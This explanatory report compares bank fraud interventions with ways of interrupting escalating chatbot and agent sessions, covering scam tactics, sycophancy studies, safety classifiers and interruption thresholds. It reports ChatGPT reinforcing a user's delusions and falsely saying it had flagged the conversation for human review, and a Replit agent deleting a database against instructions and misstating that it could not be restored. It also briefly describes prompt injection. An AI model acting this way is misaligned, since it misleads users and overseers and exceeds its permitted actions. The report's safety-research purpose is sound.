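# Fraud-prevention interventions as a model for interrupting escalating AI conversations

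## How scams and long AI conversations escalate

Banks, brokers and police forces try to interrupt people whom criminals are talking into sending money. A bank may show a warning on the payment screen, train branch staff to ask questions, hold a payment for a day or ring a relative. All of these measures are difficult because the customer has logged in properly, wants the payment to go through and may resent the interruption.

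A similar problem has appeared with AI systems. Some people have developed delusions over weeks of talking to a chatbot, or have sunk deeper into a crisis while the chatbot kept answering. AI agents, which can send messages, change files or make payments, have moved step by step towards actions that nobody can undo. The companies that run these systems have to decide when and how to step in, often against the stated wishes of the person they mean to protect. Fraud prevention has years of records on such decisions. How useful those records are depends on how similar the two kinds of escalation are.

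### Authorised fraud and its scale

In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into making a payment. If the payment is a bank transfer, the British term is authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card. Passwords and passcodes help against a thief who pretends to be the customer, but they do little when the real customer makes the payment.

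Victims in Britain lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking trade body. Cases rose 7% to 248,070, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million. In the first half of 2026, APP losses reached £316 million, up 22% on the same period of 2025, and cases reached 138,345, up 25%, according to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

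These totals exclude attempts that banks stopped, because UK Finance counts a case only when money has been lost. They also count accounts rather than people. UK Finance dates each loss to when the bank confirms the fraud, but victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so part of the 2025 figure comes from conversations that began well before 2025.

UK Finance divides APP fraud into two types. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a real solicitor, builder or tax office, and a criminal diverts the money. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but that seller, lover or investment manager is a fraudster. Redirection made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and now makes up just under a quarter. Malicious payee losses rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

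That shift matters for the comparison with chatbots. When a payment is diverted, the name the customer has in mind doesn't match the name on the account, and a bank can check for that. If the payee is the fraudster, the names match and the error is in what the customer believes about the world. To stop such a payment, the bank has to dispute that belief, and UK Finance concedes that people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead whatever the warning.

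Most of these deceptions are short. Purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, accounted for 71% of APP cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671. Longer scams are rarer and cost victims far more. Investment scams made up 6% of cases but 38% of losses, averaging nearly £15,000 a case. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case, the most of any type. A three-week conversation with a chatbot might resemble these slower frauds, which involve a relationship.

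### One scam from first contact to payment

Joyce, an American shop owner without children, was afraid of growing old alone. She is one of the repeat victims interviewed for *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), a study by AARP, the association for older Americans, and the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity. Her account, together with what UK Finance knows about romance scams in general, shows what each part of the method does.

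A romance scam starts with a false profile on a dating site or social network, and for some time nobody mentions money. One victim, Joyce, received love cards that played songs, and texts at all hours. The man wanted to know everything about her, and she was proud to tell him that she owned a store and a building with three flats. The attention produced strong feelings in her, and the fraudster also used it to learn what she lacked and what she owned.

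The scammer then asks for a modest sum to settle trouble with a visa, a medical bill or a plane ticket. Each payment makes the truth harder for the victim to admit, because doubting the scammer now means admitting that the earlier money is gone. The FINRA Foundation's researchers hypothesize that escape gets harder the deeper a target is in. The small transfer also looks like any other to the bank. UK Finance makes the same point about investment scams, where modest first payments make the larger ones that follow harder to spot.

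Secrecy keeps out the people who might object. The fraudster told Joyce that he would be too embarrassed to meet her family once they knew he had borrowed from her, so she kept quiet to protect him. Other victims in the study kept quiet because they planned to surprise their families with the winnings. Both motives feel generous to the victims, which may be why advice to beware of secrets so often fails.

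Some victims are already isolated when a scam begins, and the fraudster isolates them further. Several of the people interviewed had lost a spouse, lived alone or seldom left the house. Once the scam is underway, it causes arguments with the people they are still close to. Anne, whose husband was caught in a sweepstakes fraud, said he became more determined to prove his family wrong the longer it lasted. The study suggests that many victims come to trust the con more than their relatives.

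Urgency usually arrives late in a romance scam and early in other kinds. The scammer says that a flight leaves tomorrow or that a hospital must be paid tonight, so that the victim has no time to call a friend or sleep on the decision. Lists of fraud tactics commonly include time pressure. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), which the consultancy Axiom Economics wrote for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, lists it alongside scarcity, misplaced trust and the tendency to assume that something that looks genuine is genuine. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, has a similar list that also includes claims of official status and promises of high returns.

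In the last stage, the fraudster coaches the victim on what to say, because the bank may ask what the payment is for. UK Finance reports that some criminals who pose as police officers also recruit the victim into a fake undercover operation against fraud at the victim's own branch. This gives the victim a reason to suspect the cashier, so even an honest warning from the cashier fits the story. The victim then logs in and pays. Four-fifths of APP losses in 2025 went through Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers.

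Not every scam has all these parts or follows this order. A caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud team can persuade someone to transfer money within an afternoon. The evidence for the psychology is also weaker than the evidence for the amounts lost. The FINRA Foundation study drew on interviews, expert roundtables and earlier literature, so it can show how victims and their families recall events but not how many people encountered the same tactics and resisted them.

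### An experiment on emotional arousal

A controlled experiment has tested one part of the method. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 to play a rigged computer game designed to make them excited, frustrated or calm. When a star flashed on the screen, players had to press a key in time to win money or avoid losing it. In the excitement version, they lost a large amount, such as $5, and then won money back in small steps to the sound of applause and cash registers. In the frustration version, they won money first and then gradually lost it, to the sound of booing and buzzers. The calm version had almost nothing at stake and no sound.

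After each of eight rounds, participants looked for 30 seconds at a real advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading. One was for a car product that was supposed to save a lot of fuel. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they believed the claim and how likely they would be to buy the item if it were available locally and cost did not matter.

Excited and frustrated participants both reported a stronger intention to buy than calm ones (p = .021 and p = .019), but the groups did not differ detectably in how much they believed the advertisements. If the result holds, strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, makes people more willing to act on an offer without making the offer more convincing. Age made less difference than the team had expected. Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions like anger*,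 an account of the same experiment, quoted a researcher saying that aroused older adults may be more susceptible than younger people, but the journal manuscript reported no significant age difference in the effect of arousal.

The design has a serious flaw. The main result covers only the 139 of 231 participants whose mood changed as intended, so it excludes about 40% of them because of something that happened after random assignment. People who are excited by a silly game may also be more likely to find a fuel-saving gadget appealing. Kircanski and colleagues found no initial differences between those who responded to the game and those who did not, but they also report that the effect weakened when they included everyone. The groups were small, with 20 to 26 people each once divided by age and mood, and nobody bought anything. The Payment Systems Regulator's review notes that there is relatively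 little research on whether interventions against such vulnerabilities work in real settings, and this experiment did not test an intervention.

Even taken at face value, the finding applies to some kinds of escalation better than others. It is a reason to put time between a strong feeling and a payment, but it is of little use for understanding how a false belief slowly grows, because belief did not change.

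### Three kinds of escalating session

An escalating session is a long exchange with a chatbot or agent in which beliefs or distress intensify, or the stakes of the next action rise, step by step. These three kinds of escalation differ in what an outsider could see and when they could see it.

Sometimes a belief is what escalates. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opens with Micky Small, a 54-year-old Los Angeles writer who went to the beach one April evening for a sunset date with another writer, named Aven, but nobody came. CBS presents her story as one of several cases of delusion among ChatGPT users, and explains that such delusions can develop when a chatbot encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. The problem had arisen earlier, in the conversation, and Small did nothing at the beach that a company could have blocked.

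In other sessions the user may be in growing distress without holding any false belief. A person in trouble returns to the chatbot night after night because it is always available and its replies are patient, and each sympathetic reply makes it a little easier not to ring anyone. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. It said the model may correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against those safeguards. Distress and delusion can also overlap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, mentions a distressed user who died in an encounter with police in April 2025, and who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which it had no means of doing.

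With an agent, the stakes of the next action rise. An irreversible action is one that is impossible or very hard to undo, such as an instant payment or the deletion of files with no backup. An agent can take one by mistake. It tries to repair a fault, makes it worse and then tries a more drastic repair, with each step reasonable enough given the one before. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

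An outsider can also steer an agent into an irreversible action. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. The agent may then treat them as part of its task and send a file or a payment to the attacker.

### The conversations of Allan Brooks

The best-documented delusion case is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto and had no history of delusions. Brooks spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed his conversations from his chat history in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025).

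Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi after his young son showed him a video about its digits. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that the usual mathematics seemed too flat a way to describe the world, ChatGPT praised the insight, and its tone shifted from instructive to admiring. Within days, the conversation had produced a "theory" with an invented name. ChatGPT called it a breakthrough and supplied what looked like results, including a demonstration that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and communications.

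The stakes rose as the exchange continued. The transcripts, which Brooks later gave to Adler, run to more than a million words, longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that by the end, ChatGPT had built up the ideas that the fate of the world was in Brooks's hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the security flaws to the National Security Agency and other government bodies. Brooks did write to officials and experts, but hardly anyone replied.

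By the newspaper's count, Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery because of a reply from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He had described the theory to Gemini, without the three weeks of ChatGPT conversation in its context, and it replied that the discovery had almost no chance of being real.

Brooks went back to ChatGPT and told it that someone must report this to OpenAI at once. In the exchange Adler quotes, ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks pressed it, ChatGPT said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. Some hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. ChatGPT could not do or see any of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the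 model can neither start a human review nor tell whether an automatic flag exists.

So Brooks wrote to the support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. He received an automated screening message, then a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and how to manage its stored memories. He wrote back that his report had nothing to do with personality settings. This time he received a general message about chatbot errors, and a third exchange was no more helpful.

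Brooks's conversation had several features of a scam. It began with flattery, moved through a series of small agreements before any large claim, and later introduced an emergency with the world at risk. But nobody was after his money or told him to keep quiet, and he talked about the discovery with friends, some of whom became excited too. If he was isolated, it was in the sense that he spent hours with a single source of confirmation. When he finally looked for someone to take a report, only the chatbot that had misled him responded as if it understood.

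One case cannot show how common such episodes are, and this man is unusual at least in having given his transcripts to a newspaper. But the transcripts record the persuasion from the first message to the last, which fraud researchers seldom have.

### How agreement changes over long conversations

A language model writes each reply from the text before it. If a hundred earlier messages treat a theory as a discovery, another that does the same follows easily, while a flat contradiction would break with all of them. This is probably part of what happened to Brooks. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user sycophancy, and since 2025 they have begun to measure it over many turns instead of one.

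*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) measures how soon 17 models gave up their positions under sustained pressure and how often they changed sides. The models often gave way. The training that turns a raw model into an agreeable assistant made this worse, while larger models and those trained to reason at length held out better. The most effective remedy was prompting the model to answer from a third person's point of view, which reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates.

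The pressure in that experiment was part of its design. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead used two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, comparing how models answered with and without that context. Agreement tended to rise with context. The largest increases came when the model had a stored profile of the user, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rise was 45%. For some models, extra text alone was enough. Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. The profile result suggests that starting a new chat doesn't give a user a fresh opinion if the profile carries over, whereas Brooks got one by switching to another company's chatbot.

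*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios. In each, over 12 messages, a user slides into a romantic, messianic or paranoid delusion and then towards a harmful act. The models' replies averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how strongly they confirmed the delusion. Models offered some safety intervention in roughly a third of the turns that called for one, and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, which is how a real conversation would usually go.

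Scripts cannot show what a real user does next. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or suggested that the chatbot was sentient. Such claims, and declarations of love, were much more frequent in longer conversations. It is unclear whether talk of love keeps people in the conversation or people who stay longer are more likely to bring up love. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the percentages do not apply to chatbot use in general.

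The sizes of these effects will soon be out of date, since developers have replaced most of the models tested in 2025. The direction of the effects is better supported, because studies of scripted pressure, real context and the logs of harmed users all suggest that conversation length is itself a risk. However, none of the four studies tracked whether a rise in agreement led to a measured injury.

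### The structural comparison

A bank, a chatbot company and the operator of an agent occupy different positions when something starts to escalate.

| | Payment in a scam | Conversation with a chatbot | Session with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what misleads | A criminal | The company's own product, together with the user's replies | The agent's own errors, or an outsider's planted text |
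| What the firm can see | Payer, payee, amount, timing | Every message | Every message and every action |
| Where harm occurs | At a payment | Often at no single point | At an action such as a deletion or transfer |
| What the firm can stop | The payment | The chatbot's next reply | The action |

The bank is outside the conversation between the fraudster and the victim. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and another 17% by phone or text, so the persuasion takes place on channels that the bank does not run and cannot read. It has to guess what was said over weeks from an amount and an account number. But the bank is independent of the fraudster, and the money does not move until the bank sends it.

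A chatbot company is in nearly the opposite position. It has the entire transcript, but its own product wrote half of it. Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT the question that a good bank clerk asks a customer, but he was asking the same system that was misleading him. This suggests that a check has to come from outside the model in the conversation, whether from a person, a fixed message on the screen, or a separate program that reads the exchange without taking part in it. OpenAI had such programs, and Adler found that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

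The payment is harder to replace as a point of intervention in AI conversations. Romance scams also build slowly and contain nearly ten payments on average, but each payment has a date and an amount, and the bank can refuse it. Nothing in Brooks's million words corresponds to that. He sent his letters to officials from his own accounts, and Small travelled to the beach by herself. In cases like these, a company can't wait for a harmful act before it interrupts, because the act happens outside the conversation or never happens. It has to respond to the conversation's gradual drift, which has no obvious point at which to step in.

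Unlike ordinary chats, agent sessions have a moment when someone can intervene, because a deletion or a transfer goes through software that somebody controls and that can pause it. When an attacker has planted instructions, the case is almost exactly like authorised fraud, since the agent has valid credentials and real authority to pay, and a stranger has deceived it into using them.

An operator whose agent pauses before a payment has an advantage over a bank that calls a coached victim. The fraudster has already prepared the victim, but the agent's owner has usually never read the planted text and has no attachment to the story in it. This advantage depends on the owner seeing the action itself. If the owner sees only the agent's summary of why the payment is necessary, the attacker may have influenced that too.

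## Deciding when to interrupt

Banks interrupt a payment only when it looks risky enough, and chatbot companies have begun to treat conversations the same way. Questioning every payment would stop more scams, but customers would soon leave or learn to click through the questions. Banks and chatbot companies therefore both need an estimate of the risk and a rule for how much risk justifies interrupting.

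### How banks and AI companies score risk

When a customer presses "pay", the bank's software scores the payment in a fraction of a second. The bank has trained the scoring model on past payments, including some that customers later reported as fraud. A new payee or an amount far above the customer's usual spending typically raises the score. The software may also check whether the customer is on their usual phone, and look for anything odd, such as long pauses or a remote-control program running in the background. Most payments go straight through, but a high score may lead to a warning, a phone call or a delay.

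In authorised fraud, the phone and fingerprint belong to the real customer, so the bank has to look for signs of fraud in the payee, the amount and the customer's behaviour. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells behavioural monitoring, says in UK Finance's announcement of its 2025 figures that behavioural data can expose manipulation in real time, but he gives no error rates.

A chatbot company works from text, and its simplest tool is a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes one built from 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums the paper associates with delusions. The classifier converts each post into 384 numbers that roughly represent its meaning, then uses a fitted formula to turn those numbers into the probability that the post is delusion-related. It gives a running score when applied to every turn of a conversation. In a test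 set, it found 88% of the delusion-related posts, and 94% of the posts it flagged were flagged correctly. But the labels were rough. When two people read a sample of 100 posts, their judgment matched the forum label only 80% of the time.

Some messages look harmless unless the reader knows what came before. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who had set up a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not react, but the chatbot itself recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

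According to *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to flag worrying activity, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) also describes a specially trained model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can draw on in later chats for a limited time.

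OpenAI says its May updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not publish the underlying rates. The work covers only those two dangers, so a delusion like Allan Brooks's would probably fall outside it.

### Why most alarms are false

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of checked cases that involve the harm. Fraud affected about 1 in 10,000 payments in Ireland in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). That figure includes unauthorised fraud, so the rate for authorised fraud alone is lower.

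Suppose 100 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. It would catch 80 frauds and wrongly flag 9,999 honest payments, so about 1 in 126 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.008% without missing any more frauds.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also gives estimates per message. The table applies the detector from the payment example to a million cases of each kind.

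| What the detector checks | Base rate | Real cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish payments, for fraud | 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| ChatGPT messages, for psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| ChatGPT messages, for suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 500 | 400 | 9,995 | 1 in 26 |
| Weekly users, for psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 560 | 9,993 | 1 in 19 |
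| Weekly users, for suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 9,985 | 1 in 9 |

*About Chatbot Psychosis*, by Irina Raicu, cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Based on that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. A detector for either group that wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million people a week.

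OpenAI's estimates are uncertain because, at such low rates, a small error in the detection method changes them a great deal. If the method wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% would be false positives. OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not describing its method in detail and not committing to regular updates. In its safety posts of April and May 2026, OpenAI calls such cases rare but gives no new percentages.

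Test results can hide the base-rate problem, because researchers usually test detectors on sets in which real cases are common. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a crisis filter from the health company Verily caught 99.0% of the crises in a set of 1,800 test messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the other messages. More than 99% of its flags were therefore correct. If crises made up only 0.05% of messages, about one in 17 of its flags would be correct.

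### Long sessions multiply the checks

A detector that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns. Over 200 harmless turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Over 1,000 turns the chance rises to 63%, so the heaviest users would probably be flagged eventually even if nothing was wrong.

This calculation treats each turn as independent, which is unrealistic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked at 6,237 chatbot turns from 705 conversations with users who had experienced delusions. When the detector found a risk factor in one turn, it was more likely than usual to find the same factor in the next. False alarms probably cluster too, since someone writing a thriller will mention murder in many messages. If so, fewer than 18% of harmless sessions would set off an alarm, but those that did would tend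 to set off several.

One remedy is to wait for a second flag. If errors were independent, requiring two flags in 200 turns would cut the chance of a false alarm from 18% to under 2%. The real benefit is smaller because errors cluster, and the thriller writer who gets one flag will probably get another. Still, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* concludes that repeated or combined detections add information, and that a single detection is not enough evidence of harm.

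Repeated checks also help catch real trouble. A detector that flags only 5% of worrying turns would catch 92% of sessions containing 50 such turns, if each check were independent. Long sessions may also deserve more suspicion even before a check flags anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) grouped real conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, and in most of the groups the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

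Chatbots still tend to give worse replies in long conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of harmed users' conversations to newer models. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company could treat length as a risk signal, much as a bank treats an unusually large transaction. But length alone would be a poor trigger, because many people have long conversations about code or homework.

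### Safety classifiers on the Brooks transcripts

Adler tested whether existing tools would have detected the problem in Brooks's conversations. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed in March 2025, two months before Brooks's episode, to study emotional well-being among ChatGPT users. The classifiers identify chatbot behaviour, such as validating whatever the user feels.

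Maxwell Zeff reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. OpenAI had made the classifiers behind these figures public but had not committed to using them in its product, and Zeff said it was unclear whether the company was running any such checks at the time. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

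Adler's result shows that classifiers could detect the warning signs in Brooks's conversation, but not that a company could have used them to pick him out from other users. Adler ran the classifiers on a conversation he already knew had gone wrong, and the reports of his work give no comparable figures for ordinary conversations. In 2025 ChatGPT flattered many people who were not deluded. If the classifiers also found constant agreement when someone asked for help with a wedding speech, a high score would be weak evidence of danger.

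Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 harmed users, advise against using their set of 28 labels to separate delusional conversations from others, because several of the labelled behaviours also occur in harmless chats. Their automatic labeller made many mistakes even on these users' messages. Human readers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 it flagged for violent thoughts. Telling role-play from sincere statements was persistently difficult. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people read them.

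### Detectors that read whole conversations

The makers of Ash tested a detector on complete sessions from real use. A language model judge checked 10,000 sessions from September 2025 for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, four times each, and flagged 576 at least once. Ash's live classifier had already caught 300 of them, so psychologists reviewed the other 276 and found a real risk in 45.

That was more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing. For the next 10,000 sessions, from December, Stamatis and colleagues reviewed a session only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of four readings. This left 68 sessions to review, of which 35 contained a real risk. The stricter rule seems to have done little harm, since among the 318 September sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice, the team found no user at risk who had gone without crisis resources.

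To find what the judge missed, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing its verdicts. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless sessions, so 6 of its 11 flags were right. Its flags were right far more often than those of the detector in the payment example, partly because about 1% of sessions on a mental-health app involve these risks. If only 0.15% did, which is OpenAI's estimate for weekly users, about 1 flag in 7 would be right.

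With only six cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Four of the six researchers worked for Ash's maker, and the sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data. The judge also read the sessions afterwards, when it was too late to interrupt them.

Other detectors have done worse outside the laboratory. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared systems on conversations in which risk builds up over several turns. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. On artificial conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both came close to a perfect 1.0. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, a difference that testing on artificial data alone would not have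 revealed.

Running a judge several times, as the Ash team did, filters out random errors but not consistent ones. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a model judging chatbot replies gave the same verdicts on all three runs. Yet of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, it marked 55 as still needing one. Changing the question made more difference than repeating it. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55.

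### The threshold for interrupting

A low share of correct flags doesn't by itself make a detector useless. If a false alarm costs little and a missed fraud costs a lot, the bank should accept many false alarms for each fraud it stops. The right balance depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the payment is fraudulent
- L, the loss if the fraud succeeds
- e, the chance that an interruption prevents the loss
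- C, the cost of interrupting an honest customer, including delay and annoyance

Interrupting a fraudulent payment saves eL on average, while interrupting an honest one costs C. The bank doesn't know which kind it has, so it weighs each result by its probability. Interrupting is worthwhile when

p × eL > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C + eL) > C, so the threshold is

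p\* = C / (C + eL)

The average authorised push payment loss in 2025 was about £2,300 per case, according to UK Finance. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong interruption costs £10 and an interruption works 30% of the time. Interrupting a real fraud then saves an average of £690, so interrupting is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 10 / (10 + 690), or about 1.4%.

The detector in the payment example falls short of this, since only 1 in 126 of its flags is correct, or 0.8%. The bank should not ring every customer the detector flags, but it could ring those with the highest scores. It could also show everyone flagged a message on the screen, which is cheaper. If the message costs an honest customer 50p worth of annoyance and works one time in twenty, its threshold is about 0.4%, which is below the detector's 0.8%.

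The threshold also changes with the type of scam. With the same £10 cost and 30% success rate, it is 4.7% for the average purchase scam, where the victim loses £671, and 0.2% for a £15,000 investment scam. So the bank should act on much weaker suspicion when the possible loss is large. But victims of investment scams may be harder to persuade. If only one in fifty listened, the threshold for the £15,000 payment would rise to about 3%.

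The formula needs a real probability, and a judge model's score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. A bank can check its scores against later events, for instance by seeing whether 2% of the payments it scored at 2% were fraudulent. Even so, banks' fraud records are incomplete, because 38% of Irish fraud victims never report the fraud to their bank or any authority, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. The formula also treats each interruption separately, but a customer who has seen several false alarms may pay less attention to the next one, which lowers e.

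### Why the costs are harder to state for a conversation

A bank has a fair idea of L before it acts because it knows the amount of the payment, but a conversation has no such figure. Brooks lost three weeks and much of his peace of mind, while others have died after conversations in which a chatbot encouraged their delusions. Most people who show signs of distress will not come to serious harm, and a company seldom finds out who did. Even when it does, it may not know whether the chatbot caused the harm or the person was already becoming ill.

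C is more than a moment's annoyance. A novelist who gets a helpline number in the middle of a murder scene can ignore it, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot for the first time may take a scripted reply as a rejection and stop talking. An interruption may also make users less safe by driving them to another chatbot with weaker safeguards.

There is also little evidence on e. Many of the harmed users whom Moore and colleagues studied went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot. The researchers take this as a sign that helpline numbers may not work for everyone.

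A company can still use the formula without assigning a monetary value to distress, because only the ratio of eL to C matters. In the table above, 1 flag in 19 for psychosis or mania was right, or 18 false alarms for each real case. Acting on every such flag makes sense only if interrupting a user in real trouble does, on average, more than 18 times as much good as a wrong interruption does harm. That seems plausible for a gentle question about how the user is sleeping, but it is much less clear for ending the conversation or contacting a relative.

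Operators of AI agents are closer to the bank's position. If an agent is about to delete a database, its operator can estimate the cost of rebuilding the data and compare it with the few minutes the owner would spend checking the request.

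## Warnings and exit buttons

The least disruptive response to a suspicious payment is an on-screen warning, which takes seconds to read and which the customer can ignore. Banks have shown such warnings for years, but there are few good tests of them because fraud is so rare that a trial in a live banking app might need many millions of payments. The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated app.

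### An experiment with a mock banking app

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) describes a study in which British adults chose whether to make or cancel three payments. Of the 15,888 people recruited, 8,958 finished all three tasks. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets technical standards for sharing bank data in Britain, commissioned and funded the study.

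The tasks were to pay an invoice for a new kitchen, buy a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace and settle an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random, was a fraud. Participants read a description, looked at the accompanying email or invoice and then opened the app to pay or cancel. The fraudulent versions contained clues, such as awkward wording or a mismatched sender's address.

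Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), a preliminary report on the same experiment, describes the rewards and penalties. Participants earned half the value of each honest bill they paid and lost the full value of any payment to a fraudster. They also lost money if they cancelled an honest payment, but not if they cancelled a fraudulent one. Each £1,000 in the survey was worth £1 in real money, and nobody could finish below zero.

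The control app copied Santander's, including its standard warnings. The team then made three changes to it, alone and in combination, which gave eight designs with about 1,100 people each:

- **Behavioural messages** told customers how much they could lose, or appealed to social norms.
- **Exit buttons** let customers cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.
- **Targeted warnings** replaced the standard ones. The app asked more questions about the payment and warned mainly when it looked risky.

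The table adds each design's estimated effect to the control group's rate, so the figures are rounded.

| Design | People who made the fraudulent payment | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Behavioural messages | 18% | 51% |
| Exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Messages and exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and messages | 22% | 67% |
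| Targeted warnings and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Targeted warnings with exit buttons cut fraudulent payments by 81%. Behavioural messages alone cut them by 18%, and adding messages to the best design did not reduce them further. Targeted warnings without exit buttons had no detectable effect on fraud, but people completed more legitimate payments, probably because the app had stopped warning them about safe ones.

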